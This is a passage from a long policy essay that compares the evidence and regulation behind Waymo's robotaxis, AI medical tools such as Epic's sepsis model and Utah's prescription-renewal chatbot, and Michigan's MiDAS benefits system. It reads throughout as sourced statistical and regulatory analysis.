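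RAND's approximation is much too low for a fleet that is far safer than people. If driverless cars had a death rate 80% below the human average, the approximation would give only 177 million miles, which is too few to prove they are safer even with no deaths. An exact count gives about 580 million miles for a good chance of proving it, which Waymo could reach by the end of 2027 at 4 million miles a week. The time needed to prove a system safer than people therefore depends heavily on how much safer it is.

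### How Waymo compares with human drivers

Injury crashes are already common enough to compare with human driving. Over the 271.3 million miles, Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer that caused a serious injury or death. Its totals imply about 183 injury crashes, compared with 1,024 expected, and three that caused a serious injury or death, compared with 58. A count as low as three may partly reflect luck, but even nine would be about 85% below the human figure.

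To estimate how many crashes human drivers would have had, Waymo's researchers start with police crash records and traffic estimates from the counties where Waymo operates. They count only passenger vehicles and exclude freeways. They give more weight to the neighbourhoods where Waymo drives most, since busy districts have more crashes. Finally, they increase the number of human injury crashes, because the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) estimates that 32% of such crashes go unreported to the police.

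That last adjustment favours Waymo, but not by enough to change the conclusion. Without it, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. The figures for serious injuries and airbags have no such adjustment.

There are other difficulties with the comparison:

- **Time of day.** Crash rates are higher late at night, but the traffic data are annual averages, so Waymo cannot adjust for when its cars drive.
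- **Empty cars.** In the third quarter of 2026, 47.9% of Waymo's miles in California had no passenger, according to Hubbard, and an empty car has nobody inside to hurt. Waymo replies that it also has 82% fewer crashes in which any airbag inflates, which does not depend on whether its own car is occupied.
- **Who the human drivers are.** The benchmark includes drunk drivers and people in old cars. Beating it does not show that a Waymo is safer than a sober, attentive driver in a new car.
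- **Remote help.** Staff assisted Waymo's Californian cars 161,824 times in that quarter, or about once every 200 miles. The safety record belongs to the cars and these workers together.

Outside researchers have tested parts of this record, though often with Waymo's help. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, found that over 25 million miles, Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers generally. Compared with drivers of recent models, the reductions were 86% and 90%, so the age of the cars explains little of the difference. Claims are useful evidence because other drivers file them whether or not Waymo reports a crash.

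Waymo's research methods have passed peer review, and anyone can check its crash counts against the reports it must file with NHTSA, but its own employees wrote many of the main papers. Hawkins reported that some safety advocates say the data are incomplete. California's separate figures, which count any contact however slight, show 201 collisions in the third quarter of 2026. The rate was 6.0 per million miles, the lowest in the seven quarters the state has published in this form, but these figures also rely on Waymo's reports.

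The evidence that Waymo has fewer injury crashes on city streets is strong. The difference is too large for any of these difficulties to explain easily, and the insurance claims support the same conclusion. The evidence on freeways is much weaker, because Waymo's benchmark excludes them and the company has driven too few miles there for a comparison.

### Whether old miles count for new software

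Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Sataua that Waymo's software and vehicles change constantly, which makes it hard to draw firm conclusions from its total mileage. Today's cars may behave differently from those that drove many of the earlier miles, and Waymo (2026) announced in October that a new version of its Ojai vehicle would soon join the fleet.

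Airliner manufacturers avoid this problem by keeping their designs stable. Waymo replies that most of its miles are recent, and it did drive about 175 million of the 271 million, or 65%, in the year to June 2026. It adds that researchers often combine data from several versions of a safety technology, such as automatic braking, to measure its overall effect. That is reasonable for judging Waymo's record so far, but a passenger wants to know about the version driving today.

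The objection is more serious for rarer failures. RAND calculated that a fleet needs to drive 3.9 million miles without an injury to show that it injures people no more often than human drivers do. Waymo's fleet drives about that far in a week. Its cars do injure people, so it would need more miles than that, but if an update tripled its rate of injury crashes, the company could probably tell within weeks. Deaths are rarer, so changes in the death rate take much longer to detect. The fleet drove about 51 million miles in the second quarter of 2026. At that mileage, a quarter without a death would show only, by the rule of three, that the death rate was below about 5.9 per 100 million miles, which is more than five times the human average. No version of the software is likely to stay in use long enough for its death rate alone to show that it is as safe as human drivers.

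So far, Waymo's overall safety figures have not worsened as its software has changed. Waymo reported 91% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers in June 2025 and 95% fewer a year later, while the reduction in all injury crashes has stayed at about 82% since late 2025. These figures are cumulative, so a recent decline in safety could take time to appear, but a large increase in the rate of common crashes would probably have shown by now.

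Reimer also thinks that matching human drivers is only a starting point, and that robotaxis will have to be "magnitudes safer" to expand. Waymo's 95% reduction means about one nineteenth as many serious crashes, so by that measure it is already more than one order of magnitude safer on city streets. Passengers were taking more than half a million Waymo rides a week when Reimer made this argument, so they apparently did not need it to be safer still before they would use it.

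### Who approves a driverless car

No US authority approves driverless cars the way the FAA certifies airliners. Federal law sets safety standards for equipment such as brakes and airbags, and manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet them. NHTSA can order a recall after finding a defect and requires companies to report crashes, but it does not test how well the software drives before the cars reach the road. In 2017 the federal guidelines for driverless cars were voluntary. Kalra suggested that this might reflect uncertainty about what standards to apply and how to test them, according to RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives*.

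States decide who may operate driverless cars, and California has one of the more demanding systems. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one, and deployment. The California State Assembly counted 36 companies with permits to test with a driver and six with permits to test without one, and described Waymo as the only company with a deployment permit. A company that wants to charge for rides also needs permission from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC). On 14 August 2026 the CPUC (2026) approved an expansion of Waymo's service, which Hubbard says covers 18 counties.

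These permits let officials expand a company's operations in stages and withdraw permission when something goes wrong, but they do not require the company to prove a particular failure rate. Waymo decides whether each software release is ready using what it calls a safety case, a structured argument, backed by test results, that the system poses no unreasonable risk. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* announced tighter requirements for safety readiness and remote staff, and powers to order cars out of an area during an emergency.

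Britain has chosen a system closer to aviation's. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government must authorise a vehicle as self-driving before anyone can use it as one, and a named company is responsible for how it drives. The Act's safety principles must be designed to make these vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. This is a higher standard than Waymo's benchmark, which includes careless and drunk drivers. The Act also provides for no-blame crash investigations like aviation's.

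The British government planned to have the whole system in force in the second half of 2027. By then, Waymo will have been carrying members of the public around Phoenix without a driver for about seven years. The technology was the same in both countries, so much of the gap comes from the law and from where the companies chose to start. If Waymo's safety figures hold up, human drivers will injure people during the delay who would have been safe with driverless cars.

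### How incidents changed deployment

#### Uber and Cruise

In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. It was the first time a self-driving car had killed a pedestrian. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the software had detected her more than five seconds before the impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian. The operator had been looking at her phone. Uber had also set the car's factory-fitted emergency braking to switch off whenever its own system was driving.

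After the crash, Arizona suspended Uber's testing, and the company stopped its tests elsewhere for about nine months. Uber sold its self-driving unit in 2020. The crash slowed its competitors much less. California gave Waymo its driverless permit only seven months later. Waymo could argue that its software was different from Uber's. That may well have been true, but it also meant that Waymo could learn less from Uber's crash than other aircraft manufacturers had learned from the Comet crashes.

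Cruise, which belonged to General Motors, lost its place in the industry even faster. In August 2023 the CPUC let both Cruise and Waymo charge for driverless rides at all hours throughout San Francisco. On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian there and threw her in front of a Cruise car, which hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Three weeks later the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying the cars were unsafe and the company had misrepresented information about their safety.

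Cruise then stopped its driverless service nationwide. It later admitted sending federal investigators a false report that left out the dragging. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. The crash and the company's lack of candour both contributed to the end of funding, so it is hard to know whether an honest company would have recovered.

#### The freeway suspensions

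Waymo began offering freeway trips to passengers in California in November 2025. In May 2026 it stopped freeway trips in the Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Miami after its cars drove into construction zones. Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* reported 13 incidents in which cars passed signs for closed ramps and entered places where people were working. Waymo recalled about 4,000 vehicles to correct their software, its sixth recall.

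Waymo had also suspended all service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas the day before, partly because cars had driven into flooded areas, according to SFist (2026). It had issued a recall for the same problem two weeks earlier.

Waymo's freeway rides started to return at the end of July (Holt, *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*, 2026). On 5 November three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day another tried to pass police cars that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer had to swerve in front of it (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety". A DMV spokesperson said that earlier restrictions and corrections had not prevented further incidents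 (KQED, *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, 2026).

Waymo also paused freeway rides in other states, where California's order did not apply. Waymo said that the Route 101 incident had caused no injuries or collisions (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). To return to California's freeways, Waymo must show that its cars can reliably detect construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

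The DMV acted within six days of the incidents, before anyone had been hurt, whereas the FAA grounded the 737 MAX only after a second fatal crash. The DMV's choice was easier in some ways, because the freeway restrictions reduced Waymo's business but still let it carry passengers on ordinary streets. Hubbard estimates that Waymo's rides in California fell to about 288,000 a week in July and August, 9% below June, and then reached a record in September.

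These suspensions also show a gap in Waymo's statistics. The 95% figure is based on injury crashes, so it leaves out cars that drive through construction sites without hitting anyone, and the benchmark excludes freeways. Regulators noticed the problem because workers, police and other drivers could see it.

The three cars on Route 101 also show how software failures can cluster. When a human driver misreads a sign, the next driver will often get it right, but copies of the same software may all make the same mistake at the same closure. A fleet could therefore be very safe on average and still fail many times in one place. Calculations like RAND's assume that failures are independent, which makes a long clean record look more reassuring than it is.

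Shared software allows one correction to reach the whole fleet at once, while airlines have to modify aircraft one by one. But the corrections after May did not solve the construction-zone problem. As in aviation, finding a fault and issuing a fix helps only if the fix works, and a faulty update can also reach thousands of cars overnight.

### Did the safer companies win?

Narayanan and Kapoor, in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, use driverless cars to argue that safety leads to commercial success. They describe Waymo as cautious and open about its record, Cruise as more aggressive, Uber's unit as notoriously lax, and Tesla as often accused of using its customers as test subjects. They observe that market success has been "strongly correlated with safety" and believe that safety caused the success.

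Events at three of these companies have supported the claim. Waymo was giving more than half a million rides a week in November 2026, while Cruise and Uber's unit had left the business. Waymo's freeway suspensions are also consistent with the claim, since the leading company lost part of its market as soon as regulators judged that part unsafe.

But four companies are too few to establish a cause, and Waymo had other advantages. It started in 2009, and Alphabet could afford to fund it for many years with little revenue. Money and time may have made it safer and more successful. A smaller company under pressure to show results might have taken more risks and run out of money sooner, even if no regulator had intervened.

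Where safety decided the outcome, regulators had far more influence than customers. Cruise failed after California took away its permits, and Arizona stopped Uber's tests. Passengers could not easily compare the companies' crash rates, and Cruise's customers did not abandon it before the DMV acted. This history supports the narrower claim that safer companies win when a regulator can see failures and withdraw a licence.

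Tesla is a harder case because most of its business does not depend on such a licence. It sells cars whose software steers, brakes and changes lanes while a human driver supervises and remains responsible. A company can sell these systems throughout the United States without the permits that Waymo needs, so Tesla's customers have driven far more miles with its software than Waymo has driven without anyone at the wheel. This resembles an advisory system, except that the software acts first and the human has to notice mistakes in time, often after many uneventful miles.

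Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged in April 2025 that Tesla faced lawsuits and regulatory scrutiny, and that the eventual cost was unclear. That August, a Florida jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million over a fatal 2019 crash involving its Autopilot system. The company was then worth about $1 trillion, roughly 4,000 times the award. It was still selling driver assistance on a huge scale despite the lawsuits and federal investigations.

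Tesla's robotaxi service fits their claim better. It began in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in the passenger seat, nearly five years after Waymo opened fully driverless rides to the public in Phoenix. To remove the driver, Tesla faced much the same technical problem as Waymo and had to move more cautiously than it had with its customers' cars. While those customers remained legally responsible for watching the road, Tesla could give them the software long before it was reliable enough to drive alone.

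## AI in medicine

Tesla could sell driver assistance widely because the law left a human responsible for the driving. Within medicine, too, AI tools need very different amounts of evidence before people use them, even when a mistake could kill someone. A program that reads brain scans normally needs permission from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), but a hospital can switch on a prediction tool that comes with its records software, and anyone can ask a chatbot about chest pain.

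| Product | Who decides on its use | Evidence needed first |
|---|---|---|
| AI medical device | The FDA, then the hospital | Usually similarity to an earlier device |
| Prediction tool in hospital records software | The hospital | Whatever the hospital asks for |
| General chatbot | The patient or doctor who opens it | None |
| Utah's AI prescription renewals | A state office | A safety plan, followed by doctors' review of early cases |

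### Devices that resemble earlier devices

Most AI devices reach the US market through 510(k) clearance. The manufacturer picks a predicate, a device already legally on sale, and argues that the new device is "substantially equivalent" to it. The two must have the same intended use, and any technical differences must not raise new kinds of safety question. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) points out that this route does not require prospective testing on people. A developer can often test its software on old scans instead.

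In July 2025 the FDA's list had 1,247 AI devices, and 1,195 of them (96%) had come through the FDA's 510(k) pathway, according to FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies*. The FDA authorised ten in the decade after 1995 and 253 in 2024. By September 2026 the total had reached 1,614, and none used generative AI, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026).

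Few of these devices have been through a clinical trial. George Siontis, a cardiologist at the University of Bern, and colleagues examined the public documents for 903 of them, according to RAPS (2025), a professional body for regulatory specialists. They found clinical performance studies for about 56% of the devices and randomised trials for only 12 of them. The FDA may have received evidence that it did not publish, but hospitals can't use that evidence when choosing a device. Siontis and colleagues also warned that a device developed in one country might work less well on patients in another.

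Recalls show some of what this testing misses. By November 2024, manufacturers had recalled 60 of the 950 AI devices that Lee and colleagues studied, most often for diagnostic or measurement errors. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the share for 510(k) devices in general. That comparison somewhat overstates the difference, because many AI devices are too new to have had late recalls. Lee and colleagues also calculated recall rates that allow for this. About 3.4% of devices had their first recall in the first year, compared with about 1.6% a year over the next two. Faults seem to appear early, but after hospitals have started using the device.

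The benefit of better testing is less clear. Lee and colleagues found that devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall. In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Fraser and Caiani (2026) estimated that recalls were only 1.39 times as frequent when information on clinical studies was missing. Their 95% interval, 0.84 to 3.52, is also consistent with no difference. The number of recalls also depends on how many people use a device and complain about it. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices in Lee and colleagues' sample but had 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investor pressure to launch early may explain this, but these companies may just have more customers.

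The 510(k) route looks a bit like aviation's design stability, since both treat a new product as safe because it resembles an older one. Some evidence suggests that this works when the older product has a long record. *Association Between Regulatory Submission Characteristics and Recalls of Medical Devices* examined devices of all kinds that the FDA cleared between 2003 and 2018. Recalls were less likely when a device's predicates, the earlier devices it was compared to, were older, and more likely when the manufacturer cited more of them. These effects were modest, at about 7% and 11% of the average recall rate, respectively, for a typical difference between devices, but they fit Downer's account of aviation. The faults of an older device have had more time to emerge, and a new device that borrows features from several predicates may not closely resemble any of them.

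The resemblance is much weaker for AI. Unlike a new airliner and its predecessor, two programs from different companies that look for strokes in brain scans may share only their intended use, since the companies may have trained different networks on different patients. The newer program could miss a kind of stroke that the older one catches, and no one could predict this from the older one's record. Under 510(k), nearly every AI developer also has the motive Boeing had with the 737 MAX, to present a new product as a small change to an old one.

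### The Epic sepsis tool

Sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, accounts for about a third of hospital deaths in the United States. Patients do better with early treatment, but the first symptoms are vague. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplied software to 56% of US hospitals and health systems, released a model that calculated each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it, although the FDA had not cleared it.

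Epic reported that the model had an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the condition than to a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model scores 1.

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), Wong, Otles and colleagues tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. Its AUC was only 0.63. The model raised an alert in 6,971 stays (18%) but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%). Doctors would have had to examine about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis.

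Even this overstates the tool's usefulness, because doctors had already noticed most of the cases it caught. The patient had sepsis and did not receive antibiotics in time in only 183 of the flagged stays, so the alert might have improved treatment in only about one flagged stay in 38.

Epic's results looked better partly because of how it defined sepsis. According to University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic identified cases from billing codes and treated sepsis as starting when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model also used antibiotics as an input. When a doctor who already suspected sepsis ordered antibiotics, the order raised the model's score. Testing counted this as a successful prediction, but it didn't help the patient because the doctor already suspected sepsis.

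Another Michigan team later measured how much the model depended on doctors' own suspicions. Becker's reported in *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* that the model identified high-risk patients correctly 87% of the time when the researchers used predictions from the whole hospital stay. The figure fell to 62% when they used only data from before patients met the criteria for sepsis. It fell to 53%, barely better than guessing, when they used only predictions from before a doctor ordered a blood culture, which is when doctors most needed the model's help.

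Karandeep Singh, who co-wrote the 2021 study, said Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a different definition of sepsis. Aviation rarely has this problem because people usually agree on whether an aircraft has crashed.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in November 2022. According to STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*, the company recommended training it on each hospital's own data, adopted a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins, and addressed the problem with antibiotics. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the new version on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems and found an AUC between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version.

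Most of its alerts were still false alarms. At Michigan, about 41 of every 1,000 patients in the analysis had sepsis. With the threshold low enough to catch 60% of cases, the model would flag about 25 of the 41, but also about 163 (17%) of the other 959 patients. Only 25 of the 188 flagged patients (13%) would have sepsis. Any test for an uncommon condition has this difficulty, even one with a high AUC.

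The study leaves out 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases, the patients who developed sepsis in their first hour and had no blood count yet. Its definition of sepsis requires a doctor to have ordered cultures and antibiotics, so it can't count patients whose sepsis nobody treated. The study also did not test whether the tool saves lives.

Narayanan and Kapoor use the sepsis tool as an example of how safety limits the spread of AI in consequential domains. But the tool spread to hundreds of hospitals before the 2021 study showed how badly it worked. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the second version, which had no large independent test across several health systems until 2026. More than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first version.

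Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that having a tool is different from relying on it. STAT's *In the battle of sepsis algorithms, performance alone doesn’t predict victory* supports this, reporting that the model's first version sent so many alerts that doctors ignored them or hospitals turned them off. This kept the model from influencing many decisions, but hospitals had already installed it, and no regulator made them remove it. A competitor, Bayesian Health, obtained FDA clearance for its sepsis tool in 2026, so sepsis tools have reached hospitals with very different amounts of outside review.

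### What the FDA leaves alone

In 2016 Congress excluded some software that supports medical decisions from the legal definition of a device. To qualify, the software must meet four conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images or continuous signals, such as a heart trace.
2. It works with medical information about a patient or other medical information.
3. It supports a health professional's decision about care.
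4. It explains its recommendations well enough that the professional need not rely mainly on the software.

In January 2026 the FDA began to read these conditions more generously, as Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) explain in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*. The FDA used to treat software as a device if it gave a single recommendation instead of a list of options. It now says it does not intend to enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the other conditions are met. It also does not intend to enforce them against some programs that calculate a patient's risk of heart disease. But a program that predicts a heart attack or similar event within the next 24 hours still needs review, and a sepsis alarm seems just as urgent.

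The FDA loosened its rules for wellness products at the same time. A company can now sell a wearable that estimates blood pressure without FDA review if it sells the device only for wellness and does not claim that it diagnoses anything. The agency made both changes without asking for public comment. Gonzalez and Newberger welcome much of the new clarity but question whether the FDA put innovation ahead of patient safety.

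The 2016 exclusion depends on a professional being able to check the software's advice, so it doesn't cover patients who consult a chatbot at home. But whether a product is a medical device depends largely on its maker's intended use, and the maker of a general chatbot can say that it isn't meant for diagnosis. An FDA spokesperson told the Associated Press that the agency has not authorised any AI chatbot (Perrone, 2026, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*). The agency has also asked, in a discussion paper, how it should regulate medical devices that use generative AI.

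Patients are already using AI while the question remains open. OpenAI said in January 2026 that more than 230 million people a week asked ChatGPT about health and wellness.

The evidence on whether chatbots help people with medical questions is mixed. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 British adults descriptions of medical problems and asked them what might be wrong and where to seek care. On their own, the chatbots named a relevant condition about 95% of the time, but people using them did so less than 35% of the time, no better than a control group who used whatever they normally would. Users often left out important details or misunderstood the answers. The chatbots dated from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details.

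Clinicians may benefit more from using AI than patients do. In a 2025 study of nearly 40,000 visits to clinics in Kenya, OpenAI and the clinic company Penda Health found that clinicians with an AI assistant made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without one. The study did not show that patients recovered better. OpenAI also supplied the model, so it had an interest in a good result.

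### Microsoft's simulated patients

Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* describes stronger results, which Microsoft published in *Science* in October 2026. Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, and a group of generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system reached the right diagnosis 83% of the time. The physicians, who could use reference materials, were right 36% of the time. On more typical emergency cases, the system was right 80% of the time and the physicians 47%.

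These differences are large enough to establish with a modest number of cases. If the true success rates were 80% and 47%, about 30 cases in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. RAND's comparison of driverless cars with human drivers needed hundreds of millions of miles because fatal crashes are rare. Diagnostic mistakes are common, so a comparison can show within days that an AI system makes fewer of them. Such a brief comparison would not reveal a rare but catastrophic mistake, such as advice that kills one patient in 50,000.

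Simulated cases also leave out much of what makes medicine difficult. A real patient may forget a symptom or be too embarrassed to mention it, and the British experiment suggests that such gaps matter a great deal. Published cases have a diagnosis that somebody eventually worked out, while many people who visit a doctor have nothing seriously wrong. A system that excels at recognising rare diseases might suspect them too often in healthy people and send them for needless tests. The physicians also could not examine a patient or call a specialist, as they could in a hospital.

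The result is still good evidence that the system diagnoses a well-described case better than most generalists do. Only a trial with real patients can show whether using it improves their health.

### Letting AI renew prescriptions

In January 2026, Utah began a pilot in which a chatbot made by Doctronic renews prescriptions. The state's AI office can waive laws for one to three years for products that don't fit existing rules. The chatbot confirms the patient's identity, asks about their medical history and checks a national pharmacy database for a valid prescription. It then renews the prescription for up to 90 days or passes the patient to a doctor. According to *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), the pilot covers 192 drugs for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, and doctors review the output for the first 250 patients.

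Supervision decreases in stages, somewhat as it did with automatic landing. Doctors check every renewal at first, then 10%, then a random sample. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases during the first five months. The doctor reviewing those recommendations agreed 91% of the time. When that doctor asked for more information, a second one looked at the case. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two thought the renewal was appropriate.

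The second review could only raise the approval rate, because nobody rechecked renewals that the first doctor had accepted. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic and judged each case from information the AI had gathered. If the chatbot failed to ask about a stomach ulcer, they were unlikely to find out. Utah has since started an independent review.

The numbers are also too small to establish safety. By the rule of three, finding no serious mistakes in 250 patients would show only that the rate is below about one in 83. To show that it is below one in 10,000 renewals, doctors would have to check 30,000 renewals without finding a serious mistake. If they checked only 10% of cases, the AI would have to handle 300,000 renewals before they had checked enough.

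Utah's medical licensing board learned of the pilot from the news. In a letter that Perrone dates to March, 11 of its members called on the state to stop the pilot. The board's head, Alan Smith, pointed out that the drug list includes blood thinners, which can be dangerous for a patient who has developed internal bleeding since the last prescription. The state later removed several drugs, including one for irregular heartbeats. Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, told Perrone that Utah should have asked for data on renewals before the launch. He said officials were mostly taking the company's word.

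Delay also harms patients. Doctronic says there are 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States because people don't take their medication, and it attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting prescriptions. The company has an obvious interest in these figures, but some patients surely go without drugs because they can't get an appointment. In the pilot, doctors thought the AI was too cautious in 31% of the cases where it declined to renew a prescription. Doctronic can adjust it to approve more, but this might also let more mistakes through.

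The FDA has not intervened. Doctronic considers its AI part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. The company would not tell Perrone whether it had asked the FDA for permission. Texas and Wyoming also waive rules for AI companies, so a company that meets resistance in one state can start in another.

### Why a wrong diagnosis is hard to notice

An airline passenger is expected to arrive alive, so a death on board immediately raises questions. A hospital patient is already ill, so if a sepsis alarm fails and the patient dies, the death may look like the ordinary result of a severe infection. If a chatbot tells someone that a cancer symptom is harmless, the consequences may take a year to appear, and the doctor who finds the tumour may never hear about the conversation.

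Doctors who suspect that a chatbot contributed to a patient's illness may be unable to prove it, because they have no equivalent of the flight recorder that crash investigators use. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger et al., 2025) describes a man who replaced the salt in his diet with sodium bromide after consulting ChatGPT. He became paranoid, started hallucinating and spent weeks in hospital. His doctors recognised bromide poisoning, but without his conversation with ChatGPT, they could not establish what it had told him.

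Investigators could look for patterns across many patients instead, but errors unrelated to AI make these hard to see. A 2023 World Health Organization report estimated that medical care harms about one in ten hospital patients in high-income countries. Suppose a new AI tool raised that share from 10% to 11%. A hospital would need to compare about 15,000 patients treated with the tool and 15,000 treated without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. If the tool were used on every patient in a country with ten million hospital patients a year, it would harm 100,000 more of them each year.

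The comparison would also need a reliable count of errors, which the sepsis studies show is hard to get. If researchers identify sepsis by whether a doctor treated it, they count a patient whom both the doctor and the software missed as not having sepsis.

### Could medicine copy aviation?

In 2023 researchers at MIT and other institutions proposed using aviation as a model for overseeing AI in healthcare. They want an independent body, similar to the National Transportation Safety Board, to investigate AI systems that malfunction. Clinicians who report unsafe tools would get limited immunity, as pilots do for unintentional mistakes. They also think medicine could learn from pilot training how to teach doctors to use AI. They suggest insurers could pay hospitals more for good performance, and list six existing federal agencies that could help.

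The reporting scheme seems the most useful of these ideas, because harm from AI in medicine is easy to miss. A nurse who noticed that an alarm had failed to sound could report it before anyone had enough data for a statistical study. But immunity for those who report would not be enough, since clinicians can report only failures they recognise. Investigators would also need the tool's inputs and outputs, so hospitals and developers would have to record them.

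The strongest objection to using aviation as a guide to medicine predates modern AI. In *High Reliability versus High Autonomy*, Evans, Cardiff and Sheps (2006) put the rate of adverse events at about one in 100 in healthcare and one in a million in aviation, a 10,000-fold difference. They argued that closing the gap would require doctors to give up much of their independence, and predicted that "this will not happen". Unlike pilots, who usually die in the crashes they cause, doctors are not physically harmed by the mistakes they make on patients.

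Evans and colleagues' comparison exaggerates the difference, because a medical adverse event can be far less serious than an air accident, and patients are often already fragile. But even if only one medical adverse event in 100 were as serious as a typical air accident, healthcare would still be 100 times as dangerous by their figures. The World Health Organization's figure is ten times theirs, probably because people define harm so differently.

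AI in medicine is less likely to follow aviation's slow path because medicine tolerates more error. A hospital that accepts frequent mistakes from its staff has little reason to demand one failure in a billion from software, and it may reasonably prefer a tool that is wrong 20% of the time to a doctor who is wrong 53% of the time. Patients could benefit from that choice, but the same tolerance let hundreds of hospitals adopt a model that missed two-thirds of sepsis cases.

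Evans and colleagues describe one part of medicine that changed. American anaesthetists standardised their equipment and had manufacturers redesign gas hoses so that nobody could connect them to the wrong outlet. They did so partly because of good leadership and partly because they feared being sued.

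## Automated decisions on welfare benefits

Wrong decisions about welfare benefits are hard to notice because each person who gets a letter knows only about their own case. Between 2013 and 2019, Michigan's MiDAS system wrongly accused tens of thousands of people of fraud, and Australia's Robodebt scheme unlawfully demanded money from more than 400,000 people.

These two systems are evidence about how institutions approve automation, and how long they take to correct it when the harm is serious but spread across many people. They can't be used to judge how reliable modern AI is, because neither used machine learning and both followed simple rules that a clerk could have applied with a calculator.

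### MiDAS

In October 2013, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) opened to people claiming unemployment benefits. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) traces the project to a shortage of money. Unemployment had peaked at 15.3%, the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, and auditors thought the agency might have overlooked millions of dollars in overpayments.

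The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, a ruling from December 2020, describes how the system worked:

1. MiDAS compared employers' wage records with what claimants had reported.
2. If the two did not match, it sent the claimant a questionnaire.
3. If the claimant did not answer within 10 days online or 14 days by post, it recorded deliberate fraud. Certain multiple-choice answers had the same result, even if the claimant said the mistake was unintentional.
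4. It demanded the overpaid benefits plus a penalty of up to four times that amount.
5. If the claimant neither appealed within 30 days nor paid, the state took their tax refunds and then part of their wages.

The court called the software "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". It could not determine whether anyone had meant to deceive the agency.

MiDAS also used a formula called income spreading. As the District Court explained in another ruling, the formula divided a person's income for a quarter evenly across the weeks, even if the person had truthfully reported earning nothing in some of them. Suppose a worker earns $1,300 a week for eight weeks, loses the job, and collects $362 a week in benefits for the other five weeks of the quarter. The employer reports wages of $10,400. MiDAS divides that by 13 weeks, so the worker appears to have earned $800 in each week on benefits.

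*overpayment = 5 × $362 = $1,810*

*penalty = 4 × $1,810 = $7,240*

A worker who misses the questionnaire now owes $9,050, despite having reported everything correctly.

The agency found that Khadija Cole, one of the people who sued, had earned exactly $733.45 in each of 13 weeks. It demanded that she repay $4,706 in benefits and pay a penalty of $18,824. Cole said she never received the questionnaires. She later admitted fraud in a settlement during her bankruptcy, so hers is not a clear case of a false accusation. But hardly anyone with irregular work earns the same amount to the cent for 13 weeks, so the figure should have made somebody suspicious.

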